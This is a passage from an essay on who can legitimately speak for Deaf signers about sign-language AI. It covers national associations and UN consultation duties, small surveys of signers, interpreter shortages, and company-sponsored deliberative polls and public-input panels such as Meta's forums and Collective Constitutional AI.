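The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that this likeness has drawbacks as well as benefits and matters most in four situations. In the first, the group distrusts outsiders so much that the two sides communicate badly. In the second, the group's interests are "uncrystallized" because the issue is too new for anyone to have worked out a position, so representatives must rely on their own experience. In the third, the dominant group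 has treated the represented group as unfit to govern, and seeing members of that group in charge helps to correct the belief. In the fourth, past discrimination has left the group doubting that an institution has any right to decide for it.

All four apply to signers. Most hearing developers can talk to them only in writing or through an interpreter. AI that signs is changing so quickly that people who took a position on avatars in 2018 may want something different now. The Milan congress and the schools that followed it gave Deaf people good reason to doubt hearing institutions. The people who ran those institutions plainly thought Deaf people unfit to decide how to educate deaf children.

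Mansbridge's last situation can also tempt a company to appoint a Deaf board member for appearances, because doing so can raise its perceived legitimacy without changing any of its decisions. She warned that people may stop watching a representative who resembles them, and that choosing representatives by likeness can suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike. Having several representatives with different views helps counter that suggestion. The kind of likeness also matters. A Deaf professor from a signing family and a man who lost his hearing and learned to sign at thirty are both deaf, but they may want quite different things from a translation app.

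### National associations and the duty to consult them

A national association has the best claim to speak for signers collectively, because its members can replace its leaders. In the United States, representatives of state associations and other affiliated groups meet every two years to vote on policy, according to the National Association of the Deaf's *Our Federation*. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Ordinary Members* lists 139 national organisations, each with a majority of deaf members.

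The federation normally admits only one organisation per country. This gives a developer a contact in most of the world, but a rival association or a minority with its own way of signing may have no seat. Many Black signers in the United States, for example, use a distinct dialect called Black ASL. People who never join an association have no vote in it, and many of them probably learned to sign late or don't sign at all.

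International bodies are even further from individual signers. Joseph Murray, the federation's president, told Gallaudet University that workshops at the federation's conference in Nairobi had shown that deaf communities worldwide have clear expectations about consent and decision-making power (*Where Gallaudet stands at the intersection of sign language and artificial intelligence*). The participants were national-level deaf decision-makers from 50 countries, so the workshops are good evidence of what associations will ask for when they negotiate, but weaker evidence of what their members think.

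International law also favours associations. Article 4(3) of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states that have joined it to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people through their representative organisations. They must do so when they make laws and policies to implement the convention, and when they take other decisions on issues relating to disabled people.

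The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, defines an organisation *of* disabled people in *General comment No. 7* (2018) as one that they lead, direct and govern, and in which they form a clear majority of the members. An organisation *for* disabled people provides services or advocates on their behalf, and may put its own purposes ahead of their rights. A national association run by Deaf people therefore counts as an organisation *of* disabled people, but a charity that hearing people run for deaf children does not. The definition does not mention elections, so it is still worth asking how an association's members choose its leaders.

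The committee expects authorities to start consulting organisations early, before approving anything, and to provide sign-language interpreters. Authorities should give priority to the organisations' views on issues that directly affect disabled people, and afterwards explain how they considered those views. An authority that thinks it needn't consult has to prove that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately. The committee also wants organisations to be able to sue, with remedies that include suspending a procedure or quashing the decision. These measures protect the right to be consulted but don't give an organisation the power to refuse. General comments interpret the convention but are not themselves binding.

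Article 4(3) of the convention places the duty to consult on states. If its country has joined the convention, a health ministry that wants to let public hospitals use signing avatars has to consult, but the company designing the avatars does not. The United States, where Google is based, never ratified the convention. The World Federation of the Deaf argues that the principle should also cover private enterprises, researchers and developers, and points to signing gloves as a product that innovators praised but deaf people had no real use for. This is a reasonable moral extension of the rule.

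Signers hold this right as disabled people, though some of them reject that description. A developer also cannot satisfy the principle by consulting a general disability coalition. The committee writes that such coalitions can represent only their member organisations, not individuals, and only on matters those members have decided together.

### Researchers, employees, signers and interpreters

Deaf researchers can judge both the signing and the software, which few association leaders can do. But their authority comes from knowledge rather than election, and there are very few of them. For *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* (2025), Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues wanted to recruit ASL experts with direct expertise in AI, and found it virtually impossible. They report that only about 23 per cent of Deaf adults in the United States hold a bachelor's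 degree, so a panel of academics leaves out most of the community's experience of school and work.

Deaf researchers have begun to meet on their own terms. DeafTech 2026, a conference in Vienna, presented deaf authors as authorities on the technology, according to Gallaudet University's *AHCP program's power showcased at inaugural DeafTech conference* (2026). The broader SLxAI Summit in April 2026 drew 220 participants, most of them Deaf, from more than 50 organisations and 14 countries, along with teams from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* (2026). Everyone attended the same sessions, so the engineers were also present for those on ethics.

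A forum like this is a good place for a developer to hear objections early, but it represents only the people who could attend. SLxAI's organisers plan to adopt bylaws, and rules on membership and voting would give its statements more weight. Some participants also have a commercial interest. Khadijat Rashid, Gallaudet's provost, said before the summit that the university has a "vast trove of ASL assets" that is very valuable to AI companies. Gallaudet may well negotiate better terms for signers than they could get alone, but it is a possible supplier as well as an advocate.

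Deaf employees and advisers usually see a product long before anyone outside the company does. They can stop a bad idea before the company has spent much on it, which an association can't do if it first hears of the idea at the launch. But the company hired them and can dismiss them, and it is unlikely to pick its harshest critics, some of whom would refuse anyway. Approval from Deaf employees and advisers is therefore evidence that the product is better than it would have been without them, but it shouldn't count as the community's consent.

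Ordinary signers live with the result, which gives them an authority that no expert can replace. A patient, for example, knows whether she understood her diagnosis. But she has no mandate from other patients, and the signers a company finds most easily are online, read well and have time to spare. Deaf children are the hardest to reach, because most have hearing parents who answer for them. The UN committee allows for organisations of relatives, but it wants relatives to help disabled people speak for themselves.

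Hearing interpreters know both languages and have often seen communication fail in hospitals and courtrooms. Their evidence is useful, but they also have jobs to protect, and most did not grow up needing an interpreter. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (Bragg, Koller and colleagues, 2019) holds that even hearing people with strong ties to the Deaf community cannot speak for Deaf needs. Some interpreters would agree. Lori Whynot, a hearing interpreter who runs a university interpreting programme, said in Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* that the people with the most to gain have not been the ones asking the questions from the start.

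### What 42 questionnaires can establish

One way to avoid relying on spokespeople is to ask signers directly. Atwell and colleagues sent their survey to more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted it in 39 Facebook groups, in ten written languages. They received 42 replies in eleven months, although they had offered to donate five dollars to the World Federation of the Deaf for each of the first 1,000.

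| Should sign-language technologies be developed? | Deaf | Hard-of-hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Most respondents favoured developing the technology. Those who chose "other" tended to attach conditions, and one would say yes if Deaf researchers were involved at every step. Seventeen of the 21 Deaf respondents worried about hearing people making money, compared with three of the nine hearing respondents. Fifteen of the Deaf respondents worried about few deaf people leading or contributing.

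Even if the 21 Deaf respondents had been a random sample, support from 13 of them would be compatible with real support anywhere between about 41 and 79 per cent. They were volunteers, mostly reached through organisations and social media, so the true uncertainty is larger. Nobody in the final sample had lived in South America, although the researchers had recruited there. Respondents chose their worries from a list based on earlier research in the United States, with space to add others, so the survey may have made American concerns look universal.

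The data don't support some of the finer comparisons. Atwell and colleagues suggest that people who see deafness as a cultural identity are more sceptical of the technology than those who see it as a disability. But only two people saw it solely as a disability, and both supported the technology. Of the 13 who saw it only as a cultural identity, 10 said yes, a higher share than the 16 out of 26 who saw it as both.

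The four authors are all hearing and acknowledge that this shaped their interpretation. They also used Google Translate to read answers in other languages. Being hearing probably biased their main finding less than the details, because that finding is unflattering to hearing researchers. The written format of the questionnaire is still a bigger problem.

A survey like this can still disprove sweeping claims. A third of these respondents attached conditions, which is enough to refute a developer who says that Deaf people simply welcome the technology or a critic who says that they simply reject it. The written answers also include reasons that a developer can act on even if only one person gave them.

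### Signers who want translation

Kamikubo and colleagues ran two studies whose results complicate the argument that the field should move away from translation. They first surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners, 19 of whom had worked on sign-language processing, and 10 deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL signers. They then held eight online sessions that each paired an ASL expert with a machine-learning expert.

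Nine of the ten signers chose real-time translation from sign language into spoken or written language as a priority, and five chose translation in the opposite direction. Only one chose research into the grammar and vocabulary of sign languages, which was the most popular topic among the practitioners, at 57 per cent. The practitioners were closer than the signers to the position of the Deaf scholars Desai and colleagues, who had faulted the field for concentrating on translation and neglecting the study of sign languages for their own sake.

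Ten people are too few to establish much. All ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers recruited them through Deaf mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Even in a random sample, nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent of signers. The survey was also about working with hearing people, so translation was a natural request. The signers' biggest complaint about such work was poor communication, often because nobody had paid for an interpreter. Still, the result is too one-sided for a developer to dismiss as chance.

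Much of the conflict is only apparent, because the signers said what they wanted, while Desai and colleagues judged how a whole field divides its effort. A ranking of priorities doesn't show how much of the work each one should get. If every signer puts translation first and 100 research teams are all working on it, moving ten teams to dictionaries or teaching tools might serve those same signers better, because the hundredth translation team adds very little.

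The direction of translation also matters. Kamikubo and colleagues suggest that captions have already made speech easier to follow, but that a Deaf person who wants to sign to a non-signer still has few good tools. Signers who ask to be understood on their own terms want something different from a hearing engineer who hopes to rescue them from isolation, even if both would call it translation.

There is still disagreement over whether technology should aim to convert signing fully into other languages. *Cripping AI* (2026) questions that aim and favours systems that help hearing people learn to sign or directly benefit deaf communities. But a signer with a doctor's appointment tomorrow can't wait for the doctor to learn. The scholars are thinking about what happens to the language over decades, and a person can sensibly want a translation tool now and fear its long-term effects. The disagreement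 is hardly between two separate groups, since Alex Lu is an author of both the Desai review and the Kamikubo study.

In the paired sessions, each pair imagined starting a project together and wrote down questions to discuss, producing 150 in all. Six of the eight ASL experts asked about the reasons for doing the project, compared with three of the eight machine-learning experts. Four ASL experts and one machine-learning expert raised benefits and ethics. An ASL expert asked who should regulate and track the system in the long term, while no machine-learning expert asked about monitoring or regulation. But the machine-learning experts did consider larger issues, and one asked, "Why do we need AI for this?"

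The sessions also showed how easily a representative's point can get lost. One ASL expert wanted to ask whether a project should focus on the people, on how the technology works, or on how to present it to the community. The question went onto the slide as "Is it the people, function, or exposure?" The researchers recovered the meaning because they had recorded the signing, which a company that keeps only written notes could not have done.

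Deaf and hearing facilitators ran the sessions together, with interpreters, and the projects were hypothetical, so nobody had money or a deadline at stake. Both conditions probably made collaboration look easier than it is. The sessions show what the two groups ask when they have equal time, but not who would win an argument inside a company.

### Where interpreters are scarce

Access to interpreters explains some of the disagreement among signers. Nine of Atwell and colleagues' respondents described shortages or limited access. One complained that interpreters exploit deaf people's need by charging exorbitant fees, and that their family had gone without services as a result. Another valued the technology for giving "independence, autonomy, and critical support" when no interpreter was available. Others feared that hospitals would use it to replace the interpreters who now come. Northeastern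 University reports that respondents with limited access were more optimistic, but the paper's evidence for this is written comments, with no figures comparing them with other respondents.

Both reactions make sense. To use invented numbers, suppose a patient understands all of an appointment with an interpreter, 60 per cent of it with an AI tool, and 10 per cent with neither. Patient A gets an interpreter at nine appointments out of ten, and patient B at one out of ten.

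| Average understanding | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 91% | 19% |
| The tool fills the gaps | 96% | 64% |
| The tool replaces all interpreters | 60% | 60% |

Patient B gains a great deal whether the tool only fills the gaps or replaces interpreters. Patient A gains a little in the first case and loses far more in the second. They might agree about the tool's quality and still disagree about releasing it, because its release could leave A worse off. Both could accept a rule that keeps the interpreters, if they trusted the hospital to follow it.

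That trust is hard to earn, because a hospital with a cheap tool has less reason to look for an interpreter. People can dread a technology in a hospital even if they want it for YouTube. One survey respondent had a friend with cancer whose hospital relied on video remote interpreting, so the friend had to watch an interpreter on a screen while in extreme pain. The same respondent said that automatic captions had changed their life and expected machine signing to do something similar.

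Not all interpreters defend the present arrangement. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported from a conference of African media interpreters that they were underpaid and poorly trained, that important programmes had no interpretation, and that they planned to develop their own AI tools to translate African languages into sign language. An association in a country with many interpreters can speak with authority about what its members would lose, but its refusal shouldn't decide the matter for people elsewhere who have almost no interpretation to replace.

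### When legitimate representatives disagree

Suppose a company offers a health service a signing avatar for hospital appointments. The national association objects that hospitals will dismiss their interpreters. A group of Deaf researchers says that the avatar's facial grammar is unreadable. Signers in remote districts, who rarely see an interpreter, ask for it at once. All three views deserve consideration, but the company will be tempted to quote the remote signers because their support would help it sell the avatar.

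The researchers' objection is partly factual, so the company can test it. It should ask signers of different ages, regions and backgrounds to watch the avatar, and publish the results for each group. Buyers could use the toolkit from the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, whose checklists cover the quality, safety and ethics of automated interpreting, according to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*. If the avatar is unreadable, the remote signers' request doesn't justify releasing it, because they asked for something they could understand.

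If the avatar is readable, the association's objection is about what hospitals will do with it. The company can offer it only where no interpreter is available, let each patient decline it, and write into the contract that the licence ends if the hospital cuts its interpreting budget. Remote districts could then have a trial without patients elsewhere losing their interpreters. The association might still object to the smaller risk that remains.

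Some disagreements can't be divided this way. If one group wants the avatar to use a single national standard and another wants regional signs, a shared system may have to favour one of them. The groups may still agree on how to decide, which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities asks states to aim for. The company can also delay the contested feature and release the rest.

The company should name the bodies it will consult before it knows their answers, so that it can't keep asking until somebody agrees. It should publish the objections and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, as the committee expects of governments. If it goes ahead against the association's advice, it can truthfully say that signers in certain districts asked for the avatar, but not that the Deaf community approved it.

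## Deliberative polling

A company can also ask the general public directly, rather than a community's representatives. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) write in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, the idea that people should hear the arguments and discuss them before anyone counts their opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised one of the best-known methods, the deliberative poll. He directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several such polls on AI with technology companies.

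### From the first survey to the second

The American part of a forum that Meta held in October 2023 shows how the method works. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov first surveyed 4,082 people in the United States and asked whether they would join a series of online discussions. Of the 1,357 who were interested, YouGov invited 968 and put the other 389 in a control group, whose members would answer both surveys but not join the discussions.

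Participants received briefing material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Over a weekend they met by video in groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not volunteered to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group on to the next proposal. Towards the end of each session the groups agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The advisory committee supplied many of these experts. Afterwards all the participants took the survey again.

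The control group helps to separate the effect of the event from everything else that happened in the meantime. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50 to 60 per cent among participants and from 50 to 53 per cent in the control group. News stories, or answering the same survey twice, could explain three of the participants' ten points, which leaves seven that can be attributed to the event.

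This comparison can't correct for who turns up. The 393 Americans who took part were fewer than half of those invited and about a tenth of those first surveyed. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be easier to persuade than people who don't. YouGov's panels also consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, so the sample is only loosely random. To compensate, YouGov weights the answers so that the group matches the population on age, gender, race and education.

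### What the public would think

Fishkin's argument for the method starts from the weakness Arnstein saw in the playground surveys, which is that people answer without knowing their options. If a random sample resembles the whole population and its members study the question under good conditions, their final answers estimate what everyone would think after doing the same. Fishkin calls the results of the 2023 forum "the public's considered judgments", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a collection of news and research from the centre that houses his lab.

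The estimate is only as good as the conditions. In November 2025 Meta and the lab held a forum on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what their wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published full results for the 319 American participants, including these:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |
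| The glasses choose what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| No rules govern use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Support for glasses that always process the surroundings hardly moved, but opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. About half of that rise matches a fall in "don't know" answers, from 13.3 to 3.9 per cent. On this proposal, the discussion seems to have led people to form an opinion more often than to reverse one, which is roughly what we would expect from Fishkin's argument.

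The participants learned less about how AI works. The share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were true, rose from 38.4 to 55.0 per cent. But the share who correctly answered what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent. If a deliberative poll were used to decide whether companies may train on signers' videos, most participants would be judging a practice they did not understand, unless the briefing explained training data much better than this one did.

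One participant in five also agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Although 87 per cent of participants found the event valuable, they could have done so even if the discussion had pushed them towards an answer.

### Meta's forums

Meta began with a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, then held a much larger forum on bullying in virtual worlds. In 2023 it held its first forum on generative AI, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, divided into 166 small groups. Meta chose the countries, and the lab treats each one as a separate poll.

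Participants in all four countries became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain, the largest change, and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States. Participants also became more aware of a flaw, as agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both countries. Some of the enthusiasm may have come from using chatbots, since the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 per cent before the forum to 71.3 per cent after it.

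In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta writes that the forum's results guided features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity. The results also informed its approach to chatbot memory, because participants overwhelmingly agreed that a chatbot should use past conversations as long as users know. They also helped a team of designers choose a more neutral default style for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta claims that its earlier forum on virtual worlds played a "direct role" in its decision to offer creators mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection.

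These are real decisions, and few developers have reported as much. But "guided" and "informed" could describe a forum that changed Meta's plans or one that endorsed plans it already had. An outsider would need to know what Meta had planned before the forum to tell which happened, and Meta's account does not include this.

In October 2024 Meta held a second forum on generative AI, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided users have control and know what is happening. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standard ones.

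After this forum, the lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it acts on results, and that the organisers would tell participants what they had learned from them (*Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, reports the findings and calls them helpful, but names no product that changed.

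Meta also writes that it can return to the 2023 results over time because they concern underlying values and give "lasting direction". The lab's figures give some reason for doubt. Before deliberating, 49.8 per cent of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2 per cent in 2025. Even after deliberation, the 2025 figure rose only to 47.2 per cent. Views about chatbot memory may have been steadier, but a company that relies on a three-year-old poll should check whether they have changed.

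### Six companies and 503 people

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 was an attempt to move beyond a single sponsor, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft taking part. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should build and deploy AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names several outside reviewers who vetted the briefing material for balance and accuracy, including two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University in India. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

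Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the deliberations, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

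The companies have claimed very little change as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's focus. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together. Neither named a decision that the forum had changed, and the lab's announcement of the results includes no statement from the other four companies. This was what Arnstein called consultation, since nothing obliged any company to act on the participants' answers.

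Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider scope. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Siu (2025) writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that such "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asks policymakers to create frameworks that encourage companies to deliberate with the public.

### How many signers would be in the room?

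A sample that represents a country well can still include nobody from a small community. If signers make up a share p of the population and are as likely as anyone else to take part, the expected number in a poll of n participants is n × p, and the chance of including none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.2 per cent and 503 participants, the expected number is about one, and the chance of including none is 0.998⁵⁰³, or about 37 per cent.

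The real chance is higher, because the 503 people came from two countries with different sign languages. A commonly quoted figure for the United States is half a million ASL users, about 0.15 per cent of the population. That figure is shaky, because Ross Mitchell and colleagues found in 2006 that all the published estimates based on data went back to one study from the early 1970s, which had asked about signing in general. The table therefore applies several values of p to the American samples from Meta's forums on AI glasses and on chatbots.

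| Share of signers | Expected among 319 | Chance of none | Expected among 393 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 73% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.15% | 0.5 | 62% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 53% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 4% | 3.9 | 2% |

The last row uses a very broad definition that counts hearing people who sign a little. Even then, the poll would include only three or four signers, and perhaps no Deaf people. If 0.15 per cent of the population signs, a poll would need about 2,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one signer.

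These figures are probably optimistic, because someone whose first language is ASL has less reason to join a survey panel that works in written English, and still less to join a weekend of spoken discussion. YouGov can give more weight to a group with too few members in the sample, but weighting can't supply the opinions of a group with none. If the sample included one signer, a larger weight would only use that person's answers to represent half a million others.

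### Recruiting more signers

Oversampling means deliberately recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would warrant. The organisers can then report the group's answers separately and still give them their normal weight in the national result. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did something similar for another small population in October 2025, when it held a poll on regulating AI that drew on a Colorado law. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, each with a control group. Colorado has under 2 per cent of the country's population, so the national sample alone would have included three or four Coloradans.

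A random sample would need about 35,000 participants to include 52 signers. If the organisers recruited 52 signers directly, they would learn roughly what signers think, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Oversampling would also put signers into the small groups, where hearing participants could learn their views. The national result would stay almost the same because signers would still count for only 0.15 per cent of it.

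A separate poll of Deaf people would do more. The organisers could hold it in ASL, with briefing material by Deaf experts and questions that Deaf people had helped to choose. Signers could then debate issues such as the use of signing avatars in hospitals without first having to explain to hearing people why facial expressions matter in a signed sentence. The organisers could also put some of the same questions to the general public and publish the two sets of results side by side, so that a company could not use a combined average to hide disagreement between the groups.

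Recruiting signers would be difficult. The lab could find Coloradans by address, but nobody keeps a list of signers, and associations and Deaf mailing lists would miss many of them. The organisers might have to combine several routes, such as schools, clinics, interpreting services and social media, and report how people recruited through each route answered.

### What a mixed group would need

Some organisers will still want signers and hearing people in the same discussion. They would need at least two interpreters for the weekend, because interpreting is tiring and interpreters normally take turns in pairs. The interpreters would need the briefing material days in advance, so that they could agree with the Deaf participants on signs for terms such as "AI agent". Some signers who learned ASL late would also need a Deaf interpreter. The briefing videos and both surveys should be in ASL too,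 since otherwise signers would do the most important parts of the poll in their second language.

The moderating software could also cause problems for Deaf participants. An interpreter finishes a few seconds after the speaker, and by then a hearing participant may have taken the next turn. The queue would need a pause after each contribution, and signers would need a way to join it without speaking. If the software detects silence only by sound, it might prompt someone who is in the middle of signing. The Deaf participants and the interpreter would also have to stay on screen, large enough for people to see their faces and hands.

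Organisers should keep the video as well as the transcript. The lab uses transcripts to explain why opinions changed, but a transcript would contain only the interpreter's English for a signer.

Even with perfect interpreting, one signer among nine hearing people is likely to spend much of the time teaching them about Deaf life. Putting three or four signers in a group would help, because they could share the teaching and disagree with each other, but most groups would then have no signers.

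### Why should everyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) that giving small groups of citizens power because they have deliberated, as in deliberative polls or citizens' assemblies, would make the political system as a whole less democratic. The participants have changed their minds in response to information and arguments that nobody else has heard. Other citizens did not choose the participants and cannot remove them, so they would have to defer blindly.

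A citizen doesn't know which participant she resembles. This weakens a possible defence of deliberative polling, that because the participants resemble everyone else, deferring to them is like deferring to a better-informed version of oneself. The forum on AI glasses also asked about a future in which the glasses are common. After deliberation, 40.5 per cent supported glasses that choose what to capture but ask first, 35.7 per cent opposed them, and the rest were in the middle or had no opinion. An American who didn't take part can't tell from these results which side she would have joined, and they give her no reason to think the larger side is right.

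Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, replies that Lafont accepts only the ideal of the whole public deliberating, which is very hard to reach. He describes a "trilemma" between political equality, deliberation and mass participation, in which pursuing any two undermines the third. An election with universal suffrage gives everyone an equal vote but involves little deliberation. A deliberative poll achieves equality through random selection and also achieves deliberation, but only a few hundred people take part.

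AI might loosen this constraint. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals, so that people could contribute to far more discussions than they have time to attend. The 746 human participants found the agents useful and fair, but most preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between giving input to a single AI model and taking part directly. Agents had more influence when instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative, so signers who had to write instructions in their second language might end up with weaker representatives. Lafont's objection would also remain, because people would not have heard the arguments their agents heard.

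No company has given participants in the AI forums the power to decide, so Lafont's objection applies instead to how companies use the results. A company that cites "overwhelming consensus" among 1,545 people as a reason for millions of users to accept a feature asks those users to defer to strangers. It would do better to publish the arguments that changed participants' minds, so that others can judge those arguments themselves.

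### Who chooses the questions

A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing its topic. Meta writes that it considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is significant, difficult and broad, meaning that it affects more than one product. The breadth requirement is sensible for a company that wants general guidance, but it would exclude many of the decisions signers care about most, such as whether a particular avatar is good enough for hospitals.

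The forum on AI glasses shows how a list of options can leave someone out. Participants considered whether wearers, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use the glasses in public, or whether there should be no rules. Participants worried about bystanders' privacy, but none of the proposals they rated would have let bystanders decide. People who use sign language have a particular interest in having a say, since a camera across the street can record everything they say.

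The organisers can reply that outsiders vet the material, that participants write their own questions for the experts, and that the lab publishes the results whether or not the sponsor likes them. With six companies involved, no single one can easily tilt the agenda towards its own product. These safeguards protect the balance of the discussion once somebody has chosen the topic, but they give less protection against an interest that all the companies share, such as keeping the question "should we build this at all?" off the list. When the lab launched the Industry-Wide Forum, it said the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build "trust and legitimacy with users" (*Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). Those are reasonable commercial aims, but "legitimacy" here means perceived legitimacy. Giving a Deaf association the right to add proposals to the agenda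 would be a stronger safeguard than adding another reviewer of the briefing material.

### When a majority judges a minority's affairs

Deliberative polls have asked the public about decisions that mainly affect other people. Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues asked citizens about government use of AI in resettling refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. After participants learned more about these uses, their support for AI rose across the three decisions combined. But a random sample of citizens will include few if any people awaiting parole, and many refugees are not citizens. The poll is therefore good evidence of what an informed public would support, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the people subject to these decisions would accept the use of AI.

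Discussion can make a majority more considerate. Participants in the forum on AI glasses pointed out that constant processing could help disabled people, including hard-of-hearing users, who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. Yet after discussion, 72.7 per cent opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and decide on their own what to capture. A deaf wearer who wants uninterrupted captions might well be among the 16 per cent who supported them. The majority had considered such people, but their opinions still mostly reflected what they wanted for themselves.

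Lafont sees a use for deliberative polls that suits minorities better. In passages from her book quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she argues that a difference between considered opinion and current majority opinion could give minorities "a powerful tool to challenge consolidated majorities". Suppose most hearing people assume an avatar can adequately replace a hospital interpreter, but hearing people in a sample change their minds after watching Deaf patients try to follow the avatar. A Deaf association could take that result to the hospital and the newspapers.

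If the sample still preferred the avatar, the hospital would have learned something about the preferences of its taxpayers, who have a legitimate interest in what interpreting costs. But it would not know whether a Deaf patient can understand the avatar, and it would not have obtained anyone's agreement to be treated through it.

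## Representative panels and surveys

Members of a representative panel answer questions on their own, without a weekend of discussion, and the organisers combine the answers by a fixed rule. This lets a developer question many people cheaply and use the results in training. Anthropic did this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI did it in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

### From answers to a rule

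The organisers recruit people, often with quotas so that the panel matches a population on traits such as age, gender and income. They then decide what to show the panel, such as general principles to vote on or sample answers to compare. A rule for combining the panel's responses determines the winners. Somebody writes the winners up as principles, and the developer reviews them and trains the model to follow the ones it approves.

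Each step in turning a panel's views into a principle for an AI system can change the outcome. Suppose a phone maker wants to know what its assistant should tell a Deaf user who has a hospital appointment. If the panel is asked whether AI should make services accessible, almost everyone will say yes. If the panel instead compares an answer that recommends a signing avatar with one that explains how to request an interpreter, the same people may split 60 to 40 in favour of the avatar. A majority rule would turn that into a principle favouring avatars, while a rule requiring two-thirds support would produce no principle. Whoever writes the principle has to decide whether the panel approved of avatars for every appointment or only for routine ones, and a company lawyer may still strike it out.

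Even a text that a panel has agreed on is open to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge because both have to apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee. A model trained to "be accessible to deaf users" might offer captions, an avatar or a human interpreter, and the panel members who voted for that principle may have had different options in mind.

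### A constitution from a public vote

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed, a model checks draft answers against a written list of principles and learns to prefer the answers that fit. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they invited about 1,000 people, roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements using Polis, an open-source platform for mapping the opinions of large groups. They could also add their own statements, which allowed them to raise issues that Anthropic had not thought of.

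About half of the ideas and values in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. One principle was that responses should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

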